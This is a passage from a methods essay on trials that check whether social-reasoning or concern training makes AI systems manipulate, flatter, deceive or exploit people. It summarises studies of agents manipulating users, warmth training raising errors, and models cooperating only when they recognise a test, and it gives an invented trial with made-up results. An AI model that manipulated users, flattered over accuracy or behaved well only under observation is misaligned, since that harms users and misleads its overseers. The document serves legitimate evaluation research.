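Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested persuasion towards choices that were bad for the person, unlike giving to a children's charity. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems with one good option and three harmful ones, and a conversation with an AI agent that either tried to help or had a hidden aim. In emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with a manipulative agent and 12.8 per cent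 with the helpful one. The difference was also large in financial problems, although the paper's abstract and results section give different figures. Teaching the agent established psychological tactics made little difference.

Most people did not notice the manipulation. In the emotional problems, 86 per cent considered the manipulative agent helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the honest one. A team that measured success by user satisfaction would have missed the manipulation.

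The researchers had told these agents to manipulate people, so the result is better evidence of how susceptible people are than of what a system does without such instructions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model behaves manipulatively and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change. A toolkit trial needs both measures because the toolkit could make manipulation more successful without making it more frequent. For example, a control system might try to manipulate 10 people in 100 and succeed with three, while a treated system that reads people better tries with 10 and succeeds with six. In the phone contract task described earlier, the team could ask people which contract they want before and after the conversation and count those who switch from the cheap one to the expensive one.

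### Flattery in place of accuracy

People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and a system trained to sound caring may do the same. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five language models on these rewritten conversations, then asked them questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

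On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for instance that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher on plain questions, so only around 4 of the 11 points for false beliefs reflect a greater tendency to agree with the user.

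Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the additional training itself was probably not the cause. The warm models kept nearly all their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before, so those checks alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

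Warmth in this study was a style of writing, and no mechanism gave weight to the user's interests. A treatment that produced real concern should make a system more willing to correct a user who is about to act on a mistake. Experimenters can test for this by asking the treated and control systems the same factual questions plainly, with the user stating a false belief, with the user expressing sadness, and with both. If the treated system makes more errors than the control, mainly when the user is wrong or upset, it has learned to please users.

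### Emotional dependence

A person may enjoy every conversation with a system and still lose out if the conversations replace friends. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a conversation type (personal, impersonal or free).

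*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the researchers registered their questions and hypotheses in advance. They measured loneliness and contact with other people. They also used scales for emotional dependence on the chatbot (distress at being separated from it and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive and compulsive use).

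People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This is only a correlation, because people chose how long to talk, and loneliness may have led some to talk longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people better or worse off overall.

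People with the engaging voice scored slightly lower on dependence than people who used text, after the analysis adjusted for time spent. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. If longer use increases dependence, the adjustment leaves out part of the harm an engaging voice could do. To judge a toolkit, experimenters should first compare the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for time.

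A half-hour game cannot show whether people become dependent on the system. If developers intend it for daily use, the trial needs a follow-up over several weeks with measures like these. Without that follow-up, a good result does not support claims about long-term use.

### Favouring one person at another's expense

A system whose objective counts only its own payoff and its partner's can harm bystanders to help its partner. Suppose a system with a welfare weight of 0.3 can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 3 and a bystander loses 10. It values its own loss at 0.7 and its partner's gain at 0.9, so it accepts, although the three together lose 8 points. A selfish system would refuse because it would lose a point, so in this case adding concern for the partner makes the overall result worse.

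There is less evidence about this pattern than about persuasion or flattery. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) examines how stakes, observed norms and reputation affect favouritism among language-model agents. Favouring one's group is a little different from favouring whoever one is talking to, but a toolkit that led a system to treat its user as a member of its group could produce both.

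A trial with only two players can't detect harm to anyone outside the pair. Experimenters can add a third participant who makes no choices but whose payoff depends on what the other two do, such as a customer who must pay whatever price the system and its partner agree on. Reporting the third participant's payoff separately keeps the pair's gains from hiding a loss.

### Cooperation only under test

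A system might cooperate because it recognises that it is in an experiment. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of this problem as the rate of some behaviour in contexts that look like tests minus its rate in contexts that look like ordinary use. An average over both contexts hides this difference. If the two contexts are weighted equally, a system that always cooperates in tests and never elsewhere has the same average as one that cooperates half the time everywhere.

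In a toolkit trial, the difference has to be compared between the two versions:

| Cooperation rate | Obvious test | Ordinary-looking task |
|---|---|---|
| Control system | 50% | 50% |
| Treated system | 80% | 50% |

The gain is 30 points on the obvious test and zero on the ordinary-looking task. A team that ran only the obvious test would report a large success.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found in 2025 that a model's awareness of being tested can change the result. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, suppressing the model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert actions, and adding reasoning about being tested led to fewer. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the drop in covert actions may have come from recognising tests. A theory-of-mind treatment could have a similar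 side effect, since a system that gets better at inferring people's intentions may also get better at inferring those of experimenters.

Models often recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. A prisoner's dilemma with a table of payoffs is probably no harder to recognise.

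A model may be able to recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measures prompted and unprompted awareness separately. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of its runs on two groups of alignment tests, far less often than it could recognise tests when asked. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of loosely related phenomena. On that view, if a model doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the test has not affected it.

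Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that controlled simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct response, but it carried out the unsafe instruction.

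The best remedy is to include tasks that resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. On all three measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Experimenters could use this method to find conversations in which the system has to give something up to help the user, though many ordinary requests involve no such trade-off. The people in the trial can know they are taking part in research, as long as nothing in the system's input reveals this.

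### The verdicts

One threshold the team sets in advance might be a change of 0.2 points per round in the person's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. The team can then call a result neutral only if the data rule out larger changes.

The team also needs a rule for mixed results. The safest rule is to apply the most serious verdict, so that a gain in points cannot make up for deception. However, each extra warning measure makes a false alarm more likely. With six independent measures, each carrying the 5 per cent risk assumed earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26 per cent. The team should therefore repeat an alarming result with new participants before treating it as final, though it may have to stop the trial in the meantime. A false alarm means running another experiment, but missing a real problem could harm everyone who later uses the system.

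The table compares the treated group with the control group.

| Combination of results | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system cooperates more, including in ordinary-looking tasks and when cooperation stops paying; the person earns more; beliefs are at least as accurate; bystanders lose nothing | Beneficial | People gain, and the gain does not depend on the system's incentives |
| Predictions improve, but choices, payoffs and beliefs stay the same | Neutral | The system understands people better but does not treat them differently |
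| Messages become warmer and nothing else changes | Neutral | Only the tone has changed |
| Both sides earn more, but the system stops cooperating when cooperation stops paying | Ambiguous | People gain only while the system's interests match theirs |
| The person earns more by defecting against a more generous system | Ambiguous | The system is kinder, but people are exploiting it |
| Beliefs become less accurate, but the system appears to share the mistake | Ambiguous | This may be error, and needs a test in which the system knows the truth |
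| The system earns more and the person earns less, whatever happens to the total | Alarming | Exploitation |
| Predictions improve and the system tells more falsehoods that it rates as unlikely to be true | Alarming | Better understanding is helping it deceive |
| More people switch to a worse option after talking to the system, even if they are satisfied | Alarming | Persuasion against their interest |
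| Errors increase mainly when the user is wrong or upset | Alarming | Flattery has replaced accuracy |
| Dependence rises, or contact with other people falls, over several weeks | Alarming | The system may be displacing other relationships |
| The person and the system gain while a bystander loses | Alarming | Concern for one person is harming another |
| Cooperation rises in obvious tests but not in ordinary-looking tasks | Alarming | The improvement may disappear in real use |

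## Control groups, sample size and analysis

The following example shows how the choices made so far fit together in a trial. Its participants, systems and results are invented, but a real team would do the same calculations.

Each participant chats with an AI system for five minutes and then plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with it for money, using the payoffs given earlier. The team truthfully tells participants that their partner is an AI and that its earnings go to another participant. A computer randomly assigns each participant one of four versions of the system, all built from the same language model.

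| | Placebo fine-tuning | Fine-tuning for concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Placebo prompt** | Neither | Concern only |
| **Theory-of-mind prompt** | Theory of mind only | Both |

The theory-of-mind prompt is an instruction for the system to write private notes, before each message and before its move, about what the person believes, wants and will probably do. The fine-tuning for concern uses several thousand choices in which the model can give up points so that someone else gains. It trains the model to give up the points when the other's gain is more than 1.5 times the model's loss, which is a welfare weight of 0.4. None of the training examples is a prisoner's dilemma.

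Medical researchers call this a factorial design. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a trial that tested aspirin and an omega-3 fatty acid against bowel polyps. Every patient took two treatments, either or both of which could be a placebo. Likewise, every version in the invented trial has both a prompt and some fine-tuning, so the team never compares a treated model with an untouched one.

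*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with a system set high on theory of mind, warmth, expertise, adaptability and transparency, then turned down one trait in each other version. Participants negotiated over a job or asked for information that the system had a motive to hide. This design separates theory of mind from warmth, but it shows only what theory of mind adds to a system that has the other four traits. A factorial design also shows what theory of mind adds to a system without concern.

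### A control for each rival explanation

A long prompt on any topic can change a model's behaviour, for instance by making the model more careful. The placebo prompt therefore has the same length and layout as the theory-of-mind prompt but asks for notes on spelling and grammar. It must not tell the model to work out how to score the most points, because that could make the control version more selfish, and the treated version would then look cooperative by comparison.

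Further training can also change a model regardless of the subject of the data, because it may weaken habits the model learned earlier. The placebo fine-tuning therefore uses the same number of examples, of the same length, with the same training settings. Its examples are about dividing files between two disks, which has the same form as the choices about points, except that nobody gains or loses from the outcome.

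Private notes let the model do more computation before it acts, so a treated system might do better for that reason alone. Farrell and colleagues had a similar worry about the complexity of their networks with an attention schema. To keep computation similar across versions, the team here requires every version to write notes of 100 to 120 words and allows each the same number of calls to the model.

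Tone is the hardest thing to match. A system that reasons about the person may write more warmly, and people may cooperate because of the warmth. Their friendlier replies could then influence the system's move. The team therefore limits every message to 60 words and has a separate model rewrite the messages from all four versions in the same plain style. The rewriting model keeps every fact, question and promise, because asking what someone wants is part of using theory of mind in a conversation.

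Raters then score a sample of the messages for warmth. If the theory-of-mind versions still seem warmer, the team can't attribute a change in people's choices to theory of mind. A fifth version, with the placebo prompt and an instruction to be warm, would show how much warmth alone changes people's choices.

### Manipulation checks and blinding

To check theory of mind, the team asks the system how likely the person is to cooperate and counts how often the person makes the move it rated more likely. The team asks only after the system's own move is final, because asking earlier would prompt every version to think about the person. To check concern, the team presents each fine-tuned model with 200 giving choices of kinds not included in its training and estimates its welfare weight *λ* from its answers. The prompt must raise prediction accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, and the fine-tuning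 must raise *λ* by at least 0.05. Each treatment should also leave the other measure almost unchanged, because if fine-tuning for concern also improved predictions, the trial would no longer separate concern from understanding.

Asking people for their impressions is a weaker check. Cohen and colleagues had users rate the system's theory of mind, warmth and other traits, and had a language model score the conversations for most of the same traits. The two sets of ratings sometimes disagreed. In one scenario, showing people the system's reasoning lowered the language model's warmth ratings but raised the users' ratings. Users' ratings of theory of mind also measure whether the system seems to understand them, and a system can seem to understand people by flattering them, without predicting anything.

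Participants know that the AI has several versions but not which one they are interacting with. Raters read the messages in random order, without seeing the version, the private notes or the moves. They mark each promise to cooperate, and a program checks whether the AI kept it. The analyst writes the analysis code using data with shuffled version labels, so that the results can't influence decisions about the analysis.

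*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest real counterpart, a prisoner's dilemma with 1,152 participants and a chat before each round. The language-model agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas but otherwise had the same instructions for reasoning and choosing. The moves were called A and B because words like "cooperate" might have biased the agents. The invented trial copies both features.

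Wang and colleagues also preregistered their treatments, meaning they filed a dated plan beforehand. The plan for the invented trial fixes the main comparison, the sample size, the thresholds for the manipulation checks and the rules for excluding people. The team quizzes people on the game's rules, excludes those who fail, and then assigns everyone else a version. It excludes nobody after assignment. If someone leaves during the chat, the system still makes its move and the team counts it. Dropping these games could bias the comparison, because an evasive system may drive away the people it would have treated worst.

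### The number of pairs

Suppose the version with neither mechanism cooperates in 50 per cent of games, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 60 per cent. *Power* is the probability that a trial detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the number of pairs of one person and one system that each version needs is

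*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The second bracket adds the variances of the yes-or-no outcome in the two versions. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a rise to only 55 per cent would take about four times as many pairs.

Cohen and colleagues planned for groups of 8 or 13 people and aimed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80 per cent power. The usual calculation for that aim gives 64 people per group, as in *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, the protocol of a trial in Vietnam. The power is about 23 per cent with 13 people per group and about 15 per cent with 8. A rise in a proportion from 50 to 60 per cent is even harder to detect, because it is about a fifth of a standard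 deviation.

The team may also want to know whether theory of mind changes the effect of concern. This is an *interaction*, a difference between two differences:

(Both − Theory of mind only) − (Concern only − Neither)

Suppose the team divides *N* pairs equally among the four versions, and the outcome has a standard deviation of *σ*, here about 0.5. The average effect of concern is the difference in average outcome between one half of the pairs and the other, and its standard error is 2*σ*/√*N*. The interaction combines four averages, each based on a quarter of the pairs, so its standard error is 4*σ*/√*N*. Halving either standard error takes four times as many pairs.

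| Question, for a difference of 10 points | Total pairs |
|---|---|
| Does concern raise cooperation, averaged over both prompts? | 770 |
| Does concern raise cooperation without theory of mind? | 1,540 |
| Does theory of mind change the effect of concern? | 3,080 |

Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. If this one were 5 points instead of 10, the trial would need about 12,300 pairs, 16 times as many as the simplest comparison. Gelman (2023) explains this ratio in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. He also warns that a trial with 80 per cent power for the main effect has only 10 per cent power for an interaction half that size, and that the interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

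*Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)* (2026) makes this mistake. It describes a fertility trial with about 860 patients and claims enough power to detect a 10-point difference in the treatment's effect between two groups of patients. The formula above gives a power of about 31 per cent, or less if the groups are unequal.

Kahan and colleagues advise researchers to choose between efficiency and studying interactions, because one trial can't do both well. The most efficient analysis averages over both prompts and assumes that the treatments don't interact. The earlier calculations give reason to expect an interaction, since a system with a moderate welfare weight may use better predictions to defect against trusting people. The main comparison in the invented trial is therefore between Concern only and Neither, and its estimate of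 the interaction has a wide margin of error.

The same arithmetic applies to comparing the treatment's effect on trusting people with its effect on others. Before the chat, every participant plays one round with another person without learning the result, and the team counts those who cooperate as trusting. A formula in Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, implies that the comparison would take 56 per cent more pairs if only 20 per cent of participants were trusting than if half were. The team can set quotas for the two groups, though it may then have to turn willing people away.

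### Training runs as the unit of replication

The calculation so far treats every game as independent. This is reasonable for one model with a fixed prompt, although the result then applies only to that wording. With fine-tuning, two runs with the same data and settings can produce models that behave differently, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights are random. If the team trains only one model for concern and one placebo model, it can measure the difference between them precisely over thousands of games but can't tell whether concern training or chance caused it.

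Statisticians measure this problem with the correlation within runs, *ρ*, which is the share of the total variation due to differences between runs. Even a correlation of 0.02 matters. With cooperation rates near 50 per cent, it means that the runs' true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so the true rates of two runs of the same treatment would differ by 10 points or more about a third of the time.

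Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or teams to a treatment. With *k* runs per version and *m* pairs per run, the number of effective pairs, meaning independent pairs that would give the same precision, is

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

As *m* grows, this approaches but never exceeds *k*/*ρ*, so five runs with a correlation of 0.02 can't provide more than 5/0.02 = 250 effective pairs, however many people take part. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, use this limit to show that *k* must be greater than *nρ*. Here *nρ* is 385 × 0.02 = 7.7, so the trial needs at least eight runs per version.

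| Runs per version | Pairs per run | Pairs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No number is enough | – |
| 8 | 1,258 | 10,064 |
| 10 | 165 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 31 | 620 |
| 40 | 12 | 480 |

Using slightly more clusters than the minimum greatly reduces the number of participants needed. The trial protocol *A multicomponent family support intervention in intensive care units* applies the same rule. Its minimum was five clusters per condition, and the researchers chose eight so that each cluster would need fewer participants.

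The invented trial uses 20 runs with 31 pairs each, which gives about 387 effective pairs per version. Because each fine-tuned model can take either prompt, the team needs 20 concern runs and 20 placebo runs. With 2,480 participants in all, the trial has about 70 per cent power to detect a 10-point interaction if a run's peculiarities affect both prompts equally, and about 50 per cent if they don't.

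Forty training runs are practical if each one adjusts a small set of added weights, but not if each one trains a large model from scratch. Carauleanu and colleagues used five runs for self-other overlap, which can be enough to detect an effect as large as the fall in deception they found. A company that only wants to know how one finished model behaves can test that model alone.

These figures are approximate because the formulas assume runs of equal size and use the normal distribution, which is less accurate for yes-or-no outcomes and small numbers of runs. With 20 runs per version, the correct threshold is about 2.02 instead of 1.96, so adding a run or two would be wise. Hemming and colleagues also cite official guidance against using fewer than five clusters per arm.

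The correlation is the weakest assumption. Hemming and colleagues give 0 to 0.1 as the common range in medicine, but a value from clinics is weak evidence about fine-tuned models. If the true correlation were 0.05, the power of the invented trial would fall from 80 to about 61 per cent. The team should estimate the correlation in a pilot with several runs and simulated partners, and should not assume a lower value just to make the trial affordable.

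### The analysis

The team calculates the system's cooperation rate in each run, then compares the 20 rates for Concern only with the 20 rates for Neither. Treating all 1,240 games as independent would raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 12.

The team also has to show that people don't end up worse off. A small trial can miss a large loss, so finding no significant fall in people's payoff would not be enough. The team uses a *non-inferiority test* to check whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin set in advance. The margin is 0.2 points, the threshold suggested earlier. The treated version passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in people's average payoff lies above −0.2.

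If the system cooperates 10 percentage points more often and people play as before, their payoff rises by about 0.35 points, and the trial has about a 98 per cent chance of passing this test. If the treatment has no effect, the chance is about 30 per cent. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 1,400 effective pairs per version, but 20 runs can provide at most 1,000. The trial is therefore good at confirming a real benefit, but it will often fail to show that an ineffective treatment is harmless.

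The two main tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the team claims success only if the treatment passes both. Other claims of benefit need a correction, such as Holm's method. The team orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares them with increasingly lenient thresholds. With four claims and *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two claims pass, the third fails, and the method stops there.

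The team does not apply the same correction to tests for warning signs, such as falsehoods or losses suffered by trusting people, because that would make harm harder to detect. It relies on the repeat trial to catch false alarms.

If the main comparison shows no significant difference, the report should start with the manipulation check. If *λ* did not rise, the trial provides little evidence about concern. If it did rise, the confidence interval matters more than the *p*-value. Suppose cooperation rises by 2 points, with an interval from −5 to 9. The trial has ruled out the 10-point rise it was designed to find, but a rise of 5 points or a small fall remains possible. If the estimate were 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 13, the result would be inconclusive. The report should not call either result "no effect".

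### Invented results

Both treatments pass their manipulation checks. The theory-of-mind prompt raises the share of correct predictions from 58 to 70 per cent, and the fine-tuning raises *λ* from 0.25 to 0.35. Neither treatment noticeably changes the measure used to check the other. Half of the participants count as trusting. The last column gives participants' average estimate of how likely the system was to cooperate, made before they saw the result.

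| Version | System cooperates | System's average points | People's average points | Trusting people's average points | People's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 2.42 | 2.17 | 1.81 | 58% |
| Theory of mind only | 48% | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.65 | 59% |
| Concern only | 62% | 2.30 | 2.55 | 2.17 | 61% |
| Both | 55% | 2.53 | 2.38 | 1.70 | 66% |

In the main comparison, concern raises the system's cooperation by 12 points (95 per cent interval 5 to 19). People's average payoff rises by 0.38 points (0.11 to 0.65), so the version with concern passes the non-inferiority test. People's beliefs about the system are also more accurate than in the control group.

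The team presented half of the games as a story about two market stallholders who could lend each other equipment, in case the model recognised a table of payoffs as a test. Cooperation rose by 11 points in these games (2 to 20). The game has only one round, so the system had no future reward for cooperating. Concern only counts as beneficial in games like this one under the table of verdicts, but a game without a bystander can't show whether the system would harm one. The participants who receive the system's earnings get 0.12 points less on average. In ordinary use, this loss would fall on whoever the system works for, and they would have to accept it.

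Compared with Neither, the version with both mechanisms looks like a smaller success. Cooperation is 5 points higher (−2 to 12) and people earn 0.21 points more (−0.06 to 0.48), which also passes the non-inferiority test. If the team had tested only these two versions, it would probably have concluded that the full toolkit was harmless and perhaps helpful.

The right control for judging what theory of mind adds to a system that already has concern is a system with concern only. Compared with that control, adding theory of mind makes trusting people lose 0.47 points (0.19 to 0.75) while the system gains 0.23. By the earlier formula, a system with a weight of 0.35 cooperates only while it thinks the person is less than 75 per cent likely to cooperate, and the theory-of-mind prompt helps it identify the people above that threshold. Those people also overestimate how likely the system is to cooperate,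 since participants in this group put the chance at 66 per cent when the true rate was 55 per cent.

The interaction for cooperation is −5 points, with an interval from −13 to 3. Because the interval includes zero, this result would have been inconclusive by itself. However, the loss to trusting people was a warning sign listed in the plan, and it meets the definition of exploitation. The team therefore rates adding theory of mind as alarming and repeats that comparison with new participants and new training runs before anyone uses the combined version.

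## Running the experiment safely

Testing whether a social toolkit makes a system exploit people means exposing people to a system that might exploit them. The team should therefore start where nobody can get hurt, and add people, time and stakes only after the system has met a condition set in advance. Ethics reviewers have begun to think about AI research this way. *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, by Eto, Miller and colleagues, proposes matching the level of review to three stages of a project. *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool v2.0* describes these stages as early exploration, controlled pilots and real-world use, each riskier than the last.

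### Four stages

A toolkit trial can run in four stages. The numbers in the table are suggestions, and a serious event is one that goes beyond the risks participants agreed to, such as a mental health crisis after a conversation, a loss of real money outside the game, or an attempt by the system to contact anyone else.

| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
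| Simulated partners in an isolated environment | Faults, and exploitation of partners with known weaknesses | How people react | In 3,000 sessions, no attempt to act outside the game and no more deception than from the control system |
| Short games with capped stakes | Exploitation of people, and false beliefs | Attachment, and behaviour when more is at stake | No serious event and no confirmed alarming result |
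| Longer conversations with screened volunteers | Dependence and gradual persuasion | Effects on people who did not pass the screening | No serious event among 300 people in four weeks, and no clear rise in dependence |
| Limited field use | Behaviour with ordinary users who bring their own problems | Very rare or very slow harm | No serious event among 3,000 people |

To look for problems, the team can write simulated partners who believe everything, are upset or cannot check a claim, and run each many times against both versions of the system. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because simulated people are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people across 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often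 with them than with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) also found a large discrepancy when researchers took an experiment in which GPT-4o had played the users and repeated it with people.

Simulations can also overestimate how often a model manipulates people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that their model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic conversations than in real ones. A team should therefore not use simulated rates to predict rates with people.

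Short games limit what a person can lose. The example trial in the previous section belongs at this stage. At 20 pence a point, nobody could win more than £1, and the team would pay everyone's participation fee regardless of the result. The DeepMind researchers used a similar cap. They let people give up part of a small bonus, at most £3 in the British policy task, for fictional charities and food supplements. They acknowledge that a study with no real harm differs from real life. Their model was also much better at changing people's minds about investments than about health, and the results from India differed from the British and American ones in most comparisons. A system that passes a market-stall game in one country could therefore still give unsafe medical advice in another.

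Some harm takes weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the system's internal activations to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behavior. They first tried the adjustment on 297 people and dropped the most extreme settings. This is a good precedent for testing a treatment's strength before exposing anyone to it for a month.

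In the main trial, 23 per cent of people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations while liking the system less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a signal of dependency, though a loose one, because they classified people only by whether each measure rose or fell. Talking to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one raised the share showing this pattern from about 21 to 25 per cent, or one more person for every 23 who talked to it. By the sample size formula used earlier, a team would need around 1,500 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A stage with 300 volunteers can detect a large effect on dependence but will usually miss one of this size, so the team has to keep measuring dependence in field use.

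Limited field use means a single product, users who have agreed to take part, and a control version running alongside the treated one. The possible harm is no longer capped, because people ask about their own debts and quarrels. The system should therefore give advice but not be able to act on it, and the team should be able to move everyone back to the control version within minutes.

### Protecting the participants

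An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, should approve each stage separately, because it can learn little about the risks of a month of conversation from the plan for a five-minute game. The University of Washington asks its board to apply the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics, to AI studies and to consider how far the system has developed. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives boards separate guidance for each stage of development.

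Consent is difficult in a study of manipulation because people who expect manipulation may behave differently. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI agent had a hidden incentive. The researchers treated this as "authorized deception", told participants about the procedure beforehand, and revealed the incentive at the end. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants knew beforehand that they would talk to an AI chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but they did not know its conversational strategies.

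A toolkit trial has less reason for secrecy, because nobody has given the system a hidden aim. The team can tell all participants that some versions may mislead them or steer them towards choices that are bad for them. If both groups get the same warning, the comparison remains fair. People may be more guarded than in ordinary use, so the trial could underestimate the harm, but this is acceptable because the warning lets them make an informed choice about taking part.

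The same principle limits how far a team may conceal that the partner is a machine. In the groups suggested earlier, people know only that their partner may be a human or an AI, and they can agree in advance to have the answer withheld. But the team would be lying if it told them that the machine was a person, or let the system claim to be one when asked. Even with consent, the team should withhold the answer only in short games and debrief participants soon afterward, because in longer conversations people could grow attached to a partner they wrongly believe is human.

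Screening out vulnerable people protects them, but researchers then learn less about how the system affects them. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was undergoing treatment, which makes sense because their agents were instructed to manipulate people in harmful ways. If a toolkit trial did the same at every stage, the system would reach the public without being tested on many of the people most likely to rely on it. It would be better to exclude minors and people in an acute crisis throughout, and to admit people with milder difficulties during field use, with a trained person on call.

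Participants also need a way to end a session if something goes wrong. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, which ended the session and alerted the researchers. It's encouraging that people pressed it only for technical problems, but a button protects people only from harm they notice. In Sabour and colleagues' study, most of the people the agents manipulated considered those agents helpful, so somebody other than the participant has to watch for manipulation.

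A system that models people also creates a privacy problem that an ordinary chatbot does not. It may record in its private notes that someone is lonely, short of money or easy to persuade, although the person never disclosed this. The team should treat such inferences as personal data, store them apart from names, and delete them if the participant asks. People may disclose a lot anyway. Participants in the four-week trial rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, and the relationship-seeking versions raised this slightly.

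### Debriefing and follow-up

The team should go through the log and give each participant a list of the false claims the system made to them, with the correct facts. If the team only announced that the system may have said false things, people would have to guess which ones. Sabour and colleagues did something similar by telling people the best solution to every problem they had discussed. The debriefing in the DeepMind study included a video and a compulsory comprehension quiz.

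People who pass a quiz on the correction may still be influenced by what it corrected. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has a useful procedure for checking this. Participants rated an AI agent's advice, said how far they would rely on it, and said what they thought the agent was trying to achieve. The researchers then revealed the agent's hidden aim and asked the first two questions again. A toolkit team could likewise repeat its questions about beliefs after the correction and have a researcher speak to anyone who still believes a false claim that matters outside the game, such as one about a medicine.

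For longer conversations, ending the trial is a risk. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness about the conversations ending rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the system, and 44 per cent used their own time to do so. The researchers also sent educational material every week and finished with a long explanation of the study and resources on relationships with AI. A toolkit team should do the same, and should check on people after one month and again after several months.

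The team also has to plan for participants who drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. At that rate, a team needs to start with about 810 people to get answers from 300 after a year. Statistical corrections for dropout help only if the team can model why people left, and those in the worst state may be the hardest to reach. Paying people for the follow-up survey whether or not they finished the conversations would help, without giving anyone a reason to stay in a conversation that is upsetting them.

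### Protecting everyone else

To play the prisoner's dilemma, a system needs to send a message and choose a move. It needs no browser, email, payment account or ability to run code. Limiting the game server to those two actions and blocking every other connection removes most of the ways the system could harm people outside the experiment. Negotiations and sales tasks can use invented products and play money.

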